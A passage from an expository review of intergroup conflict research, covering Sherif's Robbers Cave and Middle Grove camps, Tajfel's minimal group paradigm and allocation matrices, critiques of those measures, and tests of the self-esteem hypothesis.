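These changes were sensible for researchers who mainly wanted to study how to reconcile hostile groups, since they needed some hostility to begin with. But they make Robbers Cave a poor test of how readily competition causes hostility. The experiment shows that competing groups can become hostile under the changed conditions, but not which change helped or how groups would behave in ordinary conditions.

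The official reason for dropping the first stage is also weaker than it sounds. Even if the boys at Middle Grove named new friends when the staff asked, they had spent days trying to see their old ones, which gives some reason to suspect that friendships across the groups still mattered.

### The adults as a third group

The staff did more to help the hostility along than supply the matches for the flag burning. In her 2014 article, Perry describes adults who took photographs during raids and were present while boys planned their revenge. When a group bullied one of its own members, the observers recorded it as a sign that a hierarchy was emerging and didn't step in. Two cooks at Robbers Cave threatened to quit unless Sherif took a stand against the cursing and food throwing.

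In most of these cases the adults failed to act, but at Middle Grove they sometimes went further. When a winning team there congratulated its opponents, the team's senior counselor called the boys "soft." Another time, one of the men suggested that the Panthers burn a fly they had caught. A boy said the fly could stand for the other team, and they burned it twice so that Harvey could get a good photograph.

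Michael Billig, who had worked with Tajfel on random grouping, argued in 1976 that the researchers were a third group at the camps, more powerful than either group of boys. They decided what the boys competed for, who was ahead, and what went unpunished. If Billig is right, the fights between the Eagles and the Rattlers resulted partly from how a strong group treated two weak ones. PsyBlog, a psychology website, goes further and presents the camps as a demonstration of how power corrupts, but three camps at which the adults were always in charge are limited evidence for that claim.

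Some of Sherif's defenders accept much of this criticism. Reicher and Haslam (2014), in *Camps, conflict and collectivism*, agree that when adults see a conflict and do nothing, children conclude that fighting is acceptable. They see this as an addition to Sherif's theory. The contest gives the groups a reason to be hostile, and the leaders' reactions help the boys decide how to treat their opponents. They value Sherif's demonstration that ordinary boys can behave viciously because of their situation, though an observer who arrived late would blame their characters.

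Adult permission can't fully explain Robbers Cave, though, because the adults at Middle Grove were just as permissive. When a few Pythons there destroyed an old piano with bricks, nobody stopped them. The staff at Middle Grove arguably did more to encourage a fight than the staff at Robbers Cave, but the two groups of boys still repaired a tent together.

### Was 1953 a failed test?

Sherif treated Middle Grove as a study that had gone wrong rather than as a finding. According to Perry, he first blamed the staff's errors of judgment and later wrote that the boys had blamed the camp administration for a planned frustration. Bazar puts these explanations in the opposite order. In their report on Robbers Cave, Sherif and colleagues say the study had to end because the boys blamed the administration.

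Kelman thought Sherif should have asked what his theory was missing, and there is a good case for this view. Realistic conflict theory predicts hostility as long as only one group can win the knives. Yet the archery contest was friendly on the fourth day, while both groups still wanted the knives.

A defender of the theory could reply that it applies to established groups, and that those at Middle Grove were not well established. This is partly fair, since the Pythons got their name only after losing a game. But the Panthers had a name, a flag and rules before the tournament, and they were the ones who came over to shake hands.

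Platow and Hunter (2014), in *Necessarily collectivistic*, defend Sherif differently. They suggest treating the shared first stage, present in 1953 and absent in 1954, as an experimental condition. On their reading, the boys at Middle Grove already had friends in the other group and felt that they all belonged together, so they took the contests in a friendlier spirit. Middle Grove would then be evidence about when competition leads to hostility, rather than a problem for Sherif.

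The boys at Winsted had also made friends before the staff divided them, but they still turned hostile, so prior friendship can't be enough to prevent hostility. It didn't prevent the abuse at Middle Grove's first baseball game either, though it may have helped later, when the boys had to decide whether to believe one another.

Reicher and Haslam, who draw on Kelman's unpublished notes, emphasize the boys' view of the adults. The more the staff tried to provoke a conflict, the more the boys suspected that the staff were the real out-group, and this brought the two groups together. Of the two explanations, this one fits the three camps better:

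| Camp | Friends across the groups before the contest | Whom the boys mainly blamed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winsted, 1949 | Yes | The other group | Lasting hostility |
| Middle Grove, 1953 | Yes | The staff | Brief hostility, then cooperation |
| Robbers Cave, 1954 | No | The other group | Raids and fights |

The boys' resentment of the staff is compatible with realistic conflict theory. They were angry at whoever kept them from winning the knives, and at Middle Grove that was often the umpire. But the theory is much less useful if nobody can predict before the contest whom the boys will see as the obstacle, and the researchers at Middle Grove guessed wrong.

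This may be in good part because the Eagles at Robbers Cave burned the flag and admitted it, whereas the Pythons at Middle Grove could truthfully deny cutting the rope. Once both groups believed the denial, they had no reason to fight over the flag and some reason to wonder who had done it. If a Python had cut the rope, the friendships from the first two days might not have calmed the Panthers. Nobody knows, because neither group at Middle Grove seriously provoked the other.

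How much the boys understood is less clear. In her 2014 article, Perry writes that one of them found a staff notebook full of observations, which confirmed a rumor that they were supposed to fight. Bazar also says that the boys discovered the experiment. But the former campers Perry interviewed had gone sixty years without knowing they had been in one. The boys could have blamed the adults for unfair treatment without knowing about an experiment, because in 1953 the unfair treatment was easy to see.

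### Beirut, the English scouts and the managers

Other researchers tried versions of Sherif's study with different people. Lutfy Diab ran a camp for 18 boys from Beirut, where the division between Christians and Muslims was an obvious possible source of conflict. According to Sprouts, a website with teaching materials, Diab formed two groups, the Blue Ghosts and the Red Genies, each with five Christians and four Muslims. Fighting soon broke out between the Blue and Red groups, not between Christians and Muslims.

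This arrangement is clever because the two possible causes would lead to different fights. The ten Christians and eight Muslims formed 80 possible Christian–Muslim pairs. Each camp group had five Christians and four Muslims, or $5 \times 4 = 20$ such pairs, so 40 of the 80 were teammates. If the boys had fought over religion, a large share of the fights should have been within the Blue or Red group.

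If the summary is accurate, a new group membership can matter more to boys at a camp than an old and important one, but a brief secondhand summary is weak evidence for this. The result is also a poor guide to religious hatred in general, because every boy depended on teammates of both religions, and parents who strongly objected to the other religion would probably not have sent their sons to a mixed camp.

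In the English study, *A Critical Test of the Sherifs' Robber's Cave Experiments*, Tyerman and Spencer (1983) observed scout troops at camp. Unlike the boys at Robbers Cave, these scouts already knew each other well. Sherif had predicted that competition would make groups more united, but solidarity within the scout groups fell during the camp. Platow and Hunter cite the study as an independent case in which existing ties kept competition friendly.

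The scouts are better evidence than Middle Grove in one respect, because they had known each other for much longer than two days. A defender of Sherif also can't easily say that the scouts lacked real groups. But scouting has adult leaders and rules about how to behave, which might keep even boys who had met that morning from raiding each other's tents. Tyerman and Spencer also found that differences in the groups' composition and motivation affected the results, so acquaintance wasn't the only factor. Some of Sherif's ideas held up, including his prediction about how individuals respond to appeals for cooperation between groups.

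Robert Blake and Jane Mouton ran similar contests with adults. In their training workshops, groups of managers worked out competing solutions to the same problem, and only one solution could win. The managers tended to overrate their own group's solution and find fault with the other's. This is evidence that adult men are also prone to the favoritism and derogation seen in Sherif's eleven-year-olds. But the workshops offered few opportunities for hostile acts such as night raids, so they can't show whether the managers would have gone beyond biased judgments.

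### What the hostile camps had in common

Boys competed at Winsted and Robbers Cave, which turned hostile, but also at Middle Grove and among the English scouts, where hostility was brief or slight. Zero-sum competition between groups is therefore not enough to produce lasting hostility, but it may still be necessary, since all of Sherif's camps included it.

The clearest difference among Sherif's three camps is whom the boys blamed when things went wrong. At Winsted and Robbers Cave they blamed the other group, and at Middle Grove they came to blame the adults. Friendship across the groups explains the outcomes less consistently. Evidence from the scouts supports this explanation, but Winsted counts against it, so it seems justified to say only that existing ties make peace more likely, perhaps because people more readily believe a denial from someone they know. The adults' tolerance of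 fighting probably made raids easier, but the adults at Middle Grove tolerated plenty of fighting too.

Separating these conditions would take many more camps, which researchers are unlikely to run. Recent reassessments have relied on archives and interviews, and have made the ethical problems harder to ignore. Bazar points out that the parents knew the camps were for research. But the letter to the Middle Grove parents promised a "wholesome cooperative living experience" and did not mention setting the boys against each other.

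## Laboratory experiments with arbitrary groups

The boys at Sherif's camps already knew their teammates when they fought, and they usually had a defeat or an insult to resent. In a laboratory, researchers can remove such influences and add them back one at a time. Jacob Rabbie and Murray Horwitz did this in the Netherlands shortly before Tajfel's experiments, and at first they found that a group label alone had almost no effect.

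### A label and a coin toss

In *Arousal of ingroup-outgroup bias by a chance win or loss*, Rabbie and Horwitz (1969) studied 112 Dutch teenagers who were strangers to one another. The experimenters randomly divided the teenagers into pairs of groups, Blue and Green, and said this was only for administrative reasons. In one condition, nothing more happened. In another, the experimenters said they had enough transistor radios for only one of the groups and tossed a coin to decide which. The teenagers then rated their first impressions of one another and of the two groups.

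Participants who had received only a label rated the two groups about equally. After the coin toss, both winners and losers rated their own group more favorably. Nobody had competed for the radios, and the losers had little reason to blame the winners for the outcome. Ryen and Kahn (1970), in *Own Group Bias*, took the result to mean that people favor their group once they have shared a common fate with it. But they also pointed to work from the early 1960s suggesting that classification alone was enough to produce favoritism.

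The lack of bias in the label-only condition is weak evidence that labels have no effect. The 112 teenagers were spread over several conditions, so only a few had just a label, and a modest bias could easily have gone unnoticed. Rabbie and Horwitz later added more subjects to this condition and did find some bias. The teenagers could also judge a stranger's friendliness from their face and manner, whereas Tajfel's subjects knew only each person's code number and group.

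### The Bristol schoolboys

In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) worked with boys aged 14 and 15. According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, the 64 boys in the first experiment came from the same year and house of one Bristol school, so they already knew each other to some extent. They came to the laboratory eight at a time.

The experimenters flashed clusters of dots on a screen, and each boy wrote down how many he thought he had seen. The experimenters then said they also wanted to study another kind of decision and, for convenience, would group the boys by their estimates. They told some boys that they tended to overestimate and others that they tended to underestimate, but had actually divided them at random. Each boy learned his own group in private and never found out who else was in it.

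He then sat alone with a booklet of allocation matrices. Each matrix had two rows of numbers, one for each of two other boys, and he picked one column, which set what both of them received. The two boys were both from his own group, both from the other group, or one from each. His own payment was whatever the others awarded him. Each point was worth only a tenth of a penny.

In the simplest kind of matrix, one boy's payoffs ran from 1 to 14 while the other's ran from 14 down to 1. No column gave both boys the same amount, and the closest were 7/8 and 8/7. A modern protocol in JoVE, a video journal of laboratory methods, scores each choice from 1 to 14 by how well the in-group member does, with 7.5 as the point of fairness. The Bristol boys' choices clustered around this point when they divided money between two members of the same group, but most of them gave more to their own group when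 they divided it between the groups.

This kind of matrix is zero-sum, so a boy's choices can't show whether he wanted to help his own group or put it ahead of the other. For a second experiment, the researchers designed matrices in which these aims lead to different choices. According to Neeson's *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination*, 48 boys took part. They looked at slides of paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky, and the experimenters told each boy that he preferred one of the painters, again chosen at random.

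### One matrix in full

Suppose a boy in the Klee group has to choose one of these columns:

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klee member (in-group) | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Kandinsky member (out-group) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |

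Each step to the right gives the in-group member one more point and the out-group member two more. In column $c$, the in-group's lead and the total paid to both boys are

$$\text{lead} = 7 - c, \qquad \text{total} = 5 + 3c$$

The right end, 19/25, gives the in-group member the most he can get and the two boys their highest joint total, 44 points, but it leaves the in-group member six points behind. The middle column, 13/13, is equal. The left end, 7/1, has the maximum difference in the in-group member's favor, six points, but he gets 12 points fewer than he could have, and the experimenter keeps 36 points that the boys could have shared.

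The matrix therefore lets a boy widen an in-group member's lead over an out-group member by giving the in-group member less, at no loss to himself. Otten (2016), in *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research*, gives the example of choosing 11 points for the in-group member and 9 for the out-group member (column 5) instead of 12 and 11 (column 6). The in-group member loses a point, but his lead grows from one point to two.

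### Pull scores

One choice isn't enough to identify a boy's aim. If he picks 13/13, he may care about equality, or he may be torn between the two ends of the matrix. Researchers therefore also give him a swapped matrix, in which the in-group member gets the row from 1 to 25 and the out-group member gets the row from 7 to 19. In this version, the 25/19 column gives the in-group member the most, the two boys the highest total and the in-group the largest lead.

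In the original matrix, the maximum difference and the largest profit are at opposite ends, while in the swapped matrix they are at the same end. A pull score measures how much this changes a person's choices. Let $r_1$ be the number of steps from his choice to 19/25 in the original matrix, and $r_2$ the number of steps from his choice to 25/19 in the swapped one. Then

$$\text{pull of maximum difference} = r_1 - r_2$$

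$$\text{pull of profit} = 12 - (r_1 + r_2)$$

Here are the scores that boys with different aims would get:

| What the boy wants | Original matrix | Swapped matrix | Pull of difference | Pull of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the biggest lead | 7/1 | 25/19 | 12 | 0 |
| Only the biggest payments | 19/25 | 25/19 | 0 | 12 |
| Only equality | 13/13 | 13/13 | 0 | 0 |
| A mixture | 12/11 | 17/15 | 3 | 1 |
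| The biggest payments, unless his group falls behind | 13/13 | 25/19 | 6 | 6 |

Tajfel and colleagues found that maximizing the in-group's lead over the out-group had the clearest effect on how the boys divided the money. The in-group's profit also affected their choices, but the joint profit of the two boys receiving the money had no significant effect. Surprisingly, the boys gave up money for their own group to keep it ahead of a group that had existed for less than an hour.

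The boy in the last row of the table only wants to avoid losing to the other group, yet he gets a pull score of 6 for maximum difference. A positive score can therefore reflect a dislike of being behind as well as a wish to be ahead, so this conclusion calls for some caution. Choices to the left of 13/13 in the original matrix are better evidence of a wish to be ahead, because a boy could have chosen 13/13, which would have made the groups equal and given his own group more.

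Bourhis and Gagnon, in the *Blackwell Handbook of Social Psychology*, add up the points each strategy would give across the six matrices that researchers usually use. Someone who always gets the most for the in-group gives it 132 points and the out-group 72. Someone who always maximizes the difference gives them 120 and 48, which is 12 fewer for the in-group and 24 fewer for the out-group. This widens the in-group's lead from 60 points to 72. The in-group's loss is fairly small, about 9% of what it could have had.

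Bourhis and Gagnon give an example from outside the laboratory. In 1988 and 1989, more than 70 Ontario municipalities with English-speaking majorities adopted English-only laws. By refusing to provide services in French, they gave up provincial money that would have paid for bilingual staff and documents. This looks like paying to stay distinct, but the two language communities had a long history of conflict, and town councilors might also have been thinking about votes.

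Bourhis and Gagnon report that people in these experiments usually compromise between fairness and favoring their own group, and that equal division has been a strong tendency in most studies using the matrices. In their 1996 experiment, participants who identified strongly with their new group favored it, while those who identified weakly divided the points equally. Platow, McClintock and Liebrand (1990), in *Predicting intergroup fairness and ingroup bias in the minimal group paradigm*, treated fairness as something a theory of minimal groups should explain. This seems right, because the average allocation can favor the in-group even when many participants show no bias.

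### Groups formed openly at random

Billig and Tajfel's 1973 experiment, which ruled out similar taste as the explanation, had four conditions that varied similarity and grouping separately:

| | Experimenter mentions groups | Experimenter doesn't mention groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar taste in paintings** | Boys believe their taste decided their group | Boys know only who shares their taste |
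| **No similarity** | Boys know that chance decided their group | Boys know only code numbers |

The boys clearly favored their own group in both conditions that mentioned groups, while shared taste alone had at most a weak effect.

Later comparisons of random and plausible groupings have had mixed results. Pinter and Greenwald review several in *A comparison of minimal group induction procedures* (2011). In 1978 Marilynn Brewer and Madelyn Silver found about as much favoritism when they told people that the groups were random as when they said that the groups reflected taste in art. In 2000 Lowell Gaertner and Chester Insko found less favoritism in random groups, and Stéphane Perreault and Bourhis found that people who flipped a coin for their group discriminated less than people who chose it. Otten suggests that a plausible label might produce more favoritism because people can give it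 a meaning. Someone who hears that he is an "overestimator" can decide that overestimators are generous, but he can find little meaning in the result of a coin toss.

So similarity, choice and meaning may add to the effect, but people can favor their group without them. An openly random label is also a fairer test of what a label alone does, because it gives people no reason to think their group differs from the other.

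### Do the matrices create the effect?

Each column of a matrix lists a payment to a member of one group and a payment to a member of the other, with their memberships printed beside the numbers. To choose a column, people have to decide how much one person should get relative to the other. Some critics have suspected that people in these experiments favor their own group because of this format.

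Gary Bornstein and colleagues made the best-known version of this criticism in 1983. They argued that the matrices mix several aims together and don't give people a clear way to express any one of them. They designed alternative matrices with one option for each aim. With these, they didn't consistently find favoritism, and they concluded that the usual result came from peculiarities of Tajfel's matrices. Turner (1983) replied in *Some comments on… 'the measurement of social orientations in the minimal group paradigm'* that people often have mixed aims and need a scale that lets them compromise. Bornstein's data give this reply some support. According to Bourhis and Gagnon, only 22% to 49% of people who used the alternative matrices stuck to a single aim throughout.

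In 2001 Gaertner and Insko found a likely reason for Bornstein's weak results. The alternative matrices revealed favoritism when people were handing out a bonus, but not when the experimenter described the money as payment. Most people think that those who do the same work should get the same pay, but they have no equally firm view about how to divide a bonus. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that a small change of wording can remove much of the effect.

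Pinter and Greenwald used the alternative matrices with American students. The students saw seven ways of dividing leftover bonus money, one at a time, and rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average ratings from two conditions were as follows.

| In-group / out-group payment | Group supposedly based on taste in art (25 students) | Openly random group (24 students) |
|---|---|---|
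| $2.10 / $1.10 | 4.24 | 5.13 |
| $2.35 / $1.50 | 4.64 | 5.29 |
| $2.20 / $1.80 | 4.68 | 5.17 |
| $1.70 / $1.70 | 3.76 | 3.21 |
| $1.80 / $2.20 | 3.64 | 2.96 |
| $1.50 / $2.35 | 3.36 | 2.96 |
| $1.10 / $2.10 | 3.72 | 3.13 |

Students in both conditions preferred options that favored their own group. The preference looks larger in the random groups, but with so few students, Pinter and Greenwald didn't find a reliable difference between these two conditions.

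The top two rows bear on Tajfel's most surprising claim, that people will sacrifice some of their group's earnings for a bigger lead. Compared with $2.35/$1.50, the $2.10/$1.10 option pays the in-group 25 cents less but widens its lead from 85 cents to a dollar. If students had mainly wanted to be ahead, they should have preferred it, but they rated it slightly lower in both conditions. They did rate it above the equal split, although the equal split also paid their group 40 cents less. On this measure, people clearly favored their group, but there is no sign that they would sacrifice its earnings to widen its lead. However, rating options one by one is easier than choosing between them, and the $2.10/$1.10 option was always presented first.

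Other measures force less comparison between the groups. In 1980 Anne Locksley and colleagues let people give up to 100 points to in-group members and, separately, up to 100 to out-group members. People could be generous to one group without taking points from the other, but they still gave more to their own. Other researchers have asked people to divide a fixed sum or choose between two options, and Bourhis and Gagnon conclude that the basic effect appears with all these measures. But researchers usually can't tell from these simpler measures whether people are trying to get the most for their group or the biggest lead over the other. The evidence that people favor their own group is therefore stronger than the evidence that they will accept fewer points for it in order to stay ahead.

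Researchers can check the pull scores by asking people afterward what they were trying to do. Bourhis and Gagnon combined four studies with 917 participants in all. People's accounts correlated moderately with their scores for equality, in-group favoritism and maximum difference (0.44 to 0.51), but the correlation for joint profit was only 0.08. People said they had tried to get the most for everybody, but their choices showed little sign of it.

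### Guessing what the experimenter wants

Participants may also infer the expected answer from the matrices. *Conversation Logic Effects in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (Blank, 2004) describes work by Norman Berkowitz, who asked participants what had suggested the experiment's purpose to them. Half pointed to the group memberships printed beside the numbers, and a third to the way the experimenter had sorted them into groups. Berkowitz found that they had acted as they thought he expected.

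Blank relates this to a rule of conversation, that people mention things because they are relevant. If an experimenter prints each person's group, participants will assume that they should use it, especially when they know nothing else about the people they are paying. This would explain why they treat the groups differently but not why they favor their own, since favoring the other group would use the information just as much. Participants may expect favoritism because they have seen it in everyday life, but then their guess about what the experimenter wants depends on the same behavior it is supposed to explain.

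In 1997 Blank also asked some participants to remember how many points they had given to each group member, a task for which they needed the group memberships. The favoritism disappeared, which would be expected if they no longer assumed that the memberships were meant to guide how they gave out points. But the memory task was difficult, and they may have been too busy to discriminate.

The 2004 article reports three further experiments. In the first, Blank sorted 128 students into "colour sensitive" and "contrast sensitive" types and varied both how hard the second task was and whether it required the group memberships. Contrary to prediction, favoritism persisted even when the memberships had another use. It also persisted in a second experiment, in which students were told that the memberships were irrelevant to the payments. The third experiment gave some support to another prediction,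 that people can be led to favor the out-group. Blank concludes that such effects exist but are weak.

That is a fair reading, and it counts for more because Blank was testing his own theory. The instructions for the first experiment also included a completed example matrix that mildly favored the in-group, which might have encouraged favoritism. To rule out such hints, experimenters should probably leave the example blank or fill it in with equal amounts for both groups.

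### How large and reliable the effect is

Researchers have reproduced the basic effect many times since 1971, but its size depends a good deal on what they measure. When Pinter and Greenwald asked students how much they liked each group, the average preference for the in-group was about 0.66 standard deviations in their first experiment, which had 42 usable participants, and 0.89 in their second, which had 73. By the usual rule of thumb, these are medium and large effects. However, both samples were small and came from one college, and students did not have to give anything up to say they liked a group.

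In 2014, Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined 212 effects from cooperation games. People cooperated more with in-group members than with out-group members, with an average $d$ of about 0.32. This figure includes real groups such as nationalities, and players in many of the games had to give something up to cooperate, so it isn't an estimate for Tajfel's task. It suggests that favoritism is usually modest when people have to act on it. If scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.32 means that a randomly chosen in-group member would get better treatment than a randomly chosen out-group member about 59% of the time, compared with 50% without favoritism.

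*Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, summarizes a 2017 meta-analysis by Emily Pechar and Rachel Kranton of more than four decades of minimal-group experiments. People consistently discriminated more when the experimenter made the group matter to them, for instance by saying that they had chosen it or that its members shared a common fate. The importance of common fate fits what Rabbie and Horwitz found with their coin toss. People also consistently discriminated more after reminders of loyalty or competition, and less after reminders of equality. High-status groups discriminated more in some studies and less in others.

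People also favor their own group when they can keep money for themselves. Otten describes experiments by Simon-Pierre Harvey and Bourhis in which each participant split Monopoly money three ways, between themselves, an in-group member and an out-group member. Participants kept the largest share but gave more of the rest to the in-group member. In a separate task, participants in poor groups favored their own group regardless of how the groups had become rich or poor, while those in rich groups strongly favored theirs only if they had earned the money.

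The evidence is less clear for automatic associations. Pinter and Greenwald used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words when, for example, the names of in-group members share a response key with pleasant words. The standard art-preference method produced little or no implicit favoritism. The largest effects came from students who had only spent 45 seconds memorizing the names in one group, without being told they belonged to it. Their effect was much larger than that of the art-preference students, with a $d$ of about 1.5 for the difference. This suggests that the test partly measured familiarity with the names, so it isn't clear how much it measured the effect of belonging to a group.

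### Young children

If people learn from years of team sports and politics to favor their own group, young children should favor theirs less. Yarrow Dunham, Andrew Baron and Susan Carey tested this in 2011 in three experiments with a total of 140 five-year-olds. They randomly assigned each child to a color group and showed the child pictures of unfamiliar children from both groups. Nobody suggested that either group was better or that the groups were competing.

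The children liked in-group children more, gave them more resources, and expected them to behave better. In the third experiment, they heard stories about good and bad things that members of both groups had done, and they remembered more of the good things about their own group. A memory bias like this could strengthen a small initial preference by giving children what looks like evidence for it.

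Group membership may even lead preschool children to discount what they have seen of a speaker's accuracy. Otten describes a study in which children watched a video of two people naming familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. Children normally trust the accurate speaker to name a new object, but they no longer preferred that speaker when he or she came from the out-group and the inaccurate speaker came from the in-group.

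These results are hard to reconcile with a 1997 experiment by Rebecca Bigler and colleagues, in which children in summer-school classrooms wore blue or yellow T-shirts for several weeks. In some classrooms the teachers used the colors to organize activities, and the children came to favor their own color. In the others the teachers ignored the colors, and the children mostly did too. Aboud and Amato, in the same handbook as Bourhis and Gagnon, conclude that belonging to a group doesn't change how children evaluate people unless an adult uses the grouping.

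The two findings may both be right, because the children knew different things about the people they were judging. Dunham's five-year-olds saw strangers and knew only their group color, which the experimenter had just pointed out. Bigler's children knew their classmates well, so they had better reasons than shirt color to like or dislike them. Aboud and Amato similarly note that people in minimal-group experiments have no other information and no norms of fairness to guide them. They also suggest that dividing rewards between exactly two groups makes people competitive, and cite Hartstone and Augoustinos (1995), who compared two groups with three in *The minimal group paradigm*. Classrooms often have more than two groups, and children there know much more about each other, so laboratory experiments probably overstate the effect of a group label in the classroom.

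Dunham's results still count against the idea that children need long experience of conflict between groups before they favor their own group. But they don't show that the tendency is innate, since five-year-olds already know a lot about families, friends and teams.

### Differences between countries

The early subjects were British and Dutch, and Pechar and Kranton's meta-analysis found that most participants were white, middle-class university students in rich countries. In an early exception, around 1980, Margaret Wetherell gave the task to schoolchildren in New Zealand. Children of European and of Polynesian descent both favored their own group, but the Polynesian children were more generous to the other one. So wanting the maximum difference between groups may not be common everywhere, even if some favoritism is.

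In 2014, Carl Falk and colleagues found more favoritism among Americans than among Japanese. Otten reports that the Americans' higher self-esteem explained only part of the difference. Because the study compared just two countries, almost any other difference between them could account for the rest, including how willing people are to tell an experimenter that their group is better.

Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Rima-Maria Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup ran minimal-group experiments in 20 countries. They found in-group favoritism in every country, but its size varied. Individualism and government effectiveness both predicted how much people discriminated, though not always in the direction researchers had expected from earlier theories.

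Favoritism appeared in all 20 countries, which is good evidence that it isn't peculiar to Bristol schoolboys or American undergraduates. The explanations for the differences between countries are much less secure. A comparison of governments has only 20 data points, however many people took part, and a simple correlation across 20 countries has to reach about 0.44 to be significant by the usual test. Countries with effective governments also tend to be richer and more individualistic, so it is difficult to say which of these matters.

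## Experiments on why a bare label changes how people share

People in a minimal-group experiment favor their own group when paying strangers, even though they know almost nothing about the strangers and earn nothing by favoring them. Two explanations have dominated the research. According to social identity theory, people want their own group to come out ahead. According to the theory of expected reciprocity, they believe that members of their own group will return favors, directly or through others. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (2015), a review of experiments with economic games, describes social identity theory as mainly about preferences and expected reciprocity as mainly about beliefs.

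It is hard to tell a preference from a belief by watching what someone does. Suppose that helping a stranger costs a player $c$ coins and gives the stranger $b$ coins, with $b$ larger than $c$. Let $w$ be how much the player values a coin for the stranger compared with a coin for herself, and let $q$ be how much likelier she thinks she is to receive the same favor if she helps. She gains by helping when

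$$wb + qb > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w + q > \frac{c}{b}$$

If helping costs her one coin and gives the stranger two, she helps only if $w + q$ is above 0.5. A label could lead her to help by raising either $w$, how much she cares about the stranger, or $q$, how much she expects in return, and her choice would be the same in both cases. To separate the two, an experimenter has to rule out any return, so that $q$ is zero, and see whether she still favors her group.

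### Wanting one's group to look good

Tajfel and Turner built their theory on the psychologist Leon Festinger's 1954 idea that people need to know how good their abilities and opinions are, and find out by comparing themselves with others. Tajfel extended this to groups, arguing that someone whose self-image rests partly on a group has a reason to make that group compare well with other groups.

A boy who has just learned that he belongs to the Klee group has nothing to be proud of yet, but he can use the booklet to decide which group gets more points. This would explain why some people accept fewer points for their own group to increase its lead over the other.

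*Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* lists three ways the theory allows people to protect their self-image: they can leave a group that makes them look bad, change what the groups are compared on, or compete. Boys in Tajfel's laboratory couldn't change groups and had nothing else to compare, so they could only compete. Outside the laboratory, a fan whose football team keeps losing can say that it has better songs. If the theory is right, minimal-group experiments probably overstate how often people protect their self-image by treating another group worse.

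### Does favoritism make people feel better?

In 1988, Dominic Abrams and Michael Hogg drew two predictions from this argument, known together as the self-esteem hypothesis. The first is that people feel better about themselves after favoring their own group. The second is that people with low self-esteem favor their group more because they have a greater need to feel better about themselves.

Penelope Oakes and Turner had already tested the first in 1980. They divided people by taste in paintings, then had some fill in the usual booklet while the others read a newspaper article. Those who filled in the booklet favored their group and then rated themselves more highly than the newspaper readers did. But making decisions about other people's money may make people feel better about themselves than reading a newspaper does, even if they favor nobody.

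Hogg, Turner and colleagues (1986), in *Social Categorization, Intergroup Behaviour and Self-Esteem*, gave the booklet to all 52 of their subjects, Bristol schoolboys aged 11 and 12. Some divided points between two groups, and others divided points between themselves and another boy. Half of each set were told to get as many points as possible for their own side, and half to get as many as possible for both sides. On a combined self-esteem scale with an average of zero, the boys who competed for their group scored 0.35 and those who cooperated scored −0.32.

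The result fits social identity theory, but the boys who competed for themselves scored almost the same, at 0.33. Perhaps boys simply feel good after trying to win at a task. They may also have been pleased that they had done what the experimenter asked. Hogg and colleagues repeated the experiment to check this and couldn't entirely rule it out.

The most careful early test, Lemyre and Smith's (1985) *Intergroup Discrimination and Self-Esteem in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, used eight conditions. In a lecture hall, 135 Canadian students drew slips of paper, about three quarters of which said the student had been randomly placed in Group Red. The students didn't know that there was no Group Blue. Everyone divided points between strangers and answered five sets of questions about how they felt about themselves at that moment, in an order that depended on the condition. The table shows average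 scores on a scale that combines all five sets, with zero as the overall average.

| What students did before rating themselves | Ungrouped students | Students in Group Red |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Divided points between two strangers with no group | −0.23 | |
| Divided points between a Red and a Blue member | | 0.30 |
| Divided points between two Red members | | −0.28 |
| Divided points between two Blue members | | 0.00 |
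| Had to give Red and Blue equal points | | −0.33 |
| Had to give Red more points | | 0.17 |

Grouped students who could or had to favor Red felt better about themselves than grouped students who couldn't. This addresses the objection to the newspaper study, because students who divided points between two members of the same group did a comparable task without benefiting.

But favoritism only brought the students back to where they would have been without a group. Those who favored Red scored 0.30, and ungrouped students who had done nothing yet scored 0.29. Lemyre and Smith suggest that being put into a group is slightly threatening because it raises the question of how the group compares, and that favoritism removes the threat. However, ungrouped students who divided points between strangers also scored low, though they had no group to worry about. Lemyre and Smith guess that these students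 suspected others of making decisions about them.

If that guess is right, the rest of the table is harder to interpret. A student who has to give Red more points may assume that the other Reds have to do the same, and so expect to get more points herself. Her higher self-esteem could then come from the points she expects rather than from her group's lead.

Lemyre and Smith also looked at the 18 students who were free to favor Red over Blue. Those who felt best about themselves tended to choose large payments for their group rather than a large lead over the other group. This fits poorly with social identity theory, in which the lead should make people feel good, but 18 students are too few to settle the question. Also, only three of the five questionnaires showed the expected combination of grouping and task.

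Mark Rubin and Miles Hewstone counted the results of such studies in 1998. Brown (2000), in *Social Identity Theory*, reports that 9 of 12 tests supported the first prediction, that favoritism raises self-esteem, but only 3 of 19 supported the second, that low self-esteem leads to favoritism. This count is a crude measure because small studies often miss real effects. Still, 3 in 19 isn't much better than the roughly 1 in 20 expected by chance.

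If favoritism makes people feel better, but people who feel bad don't show more of it, then feeling better may be a side effect of favoritism and not the reason for it. Turner replied that the theory never made either prediction. He argued that people of low standing have other ways to respond, and that many of the studies measured how people feel about themselves in general when they should have measured how they feel about their group at the time. His point about measurement is reasonable, but Brown notes that two of the most supportive experiments, by Oakes and Turner and by Lemyre and Smith, measured personal self-esteem.

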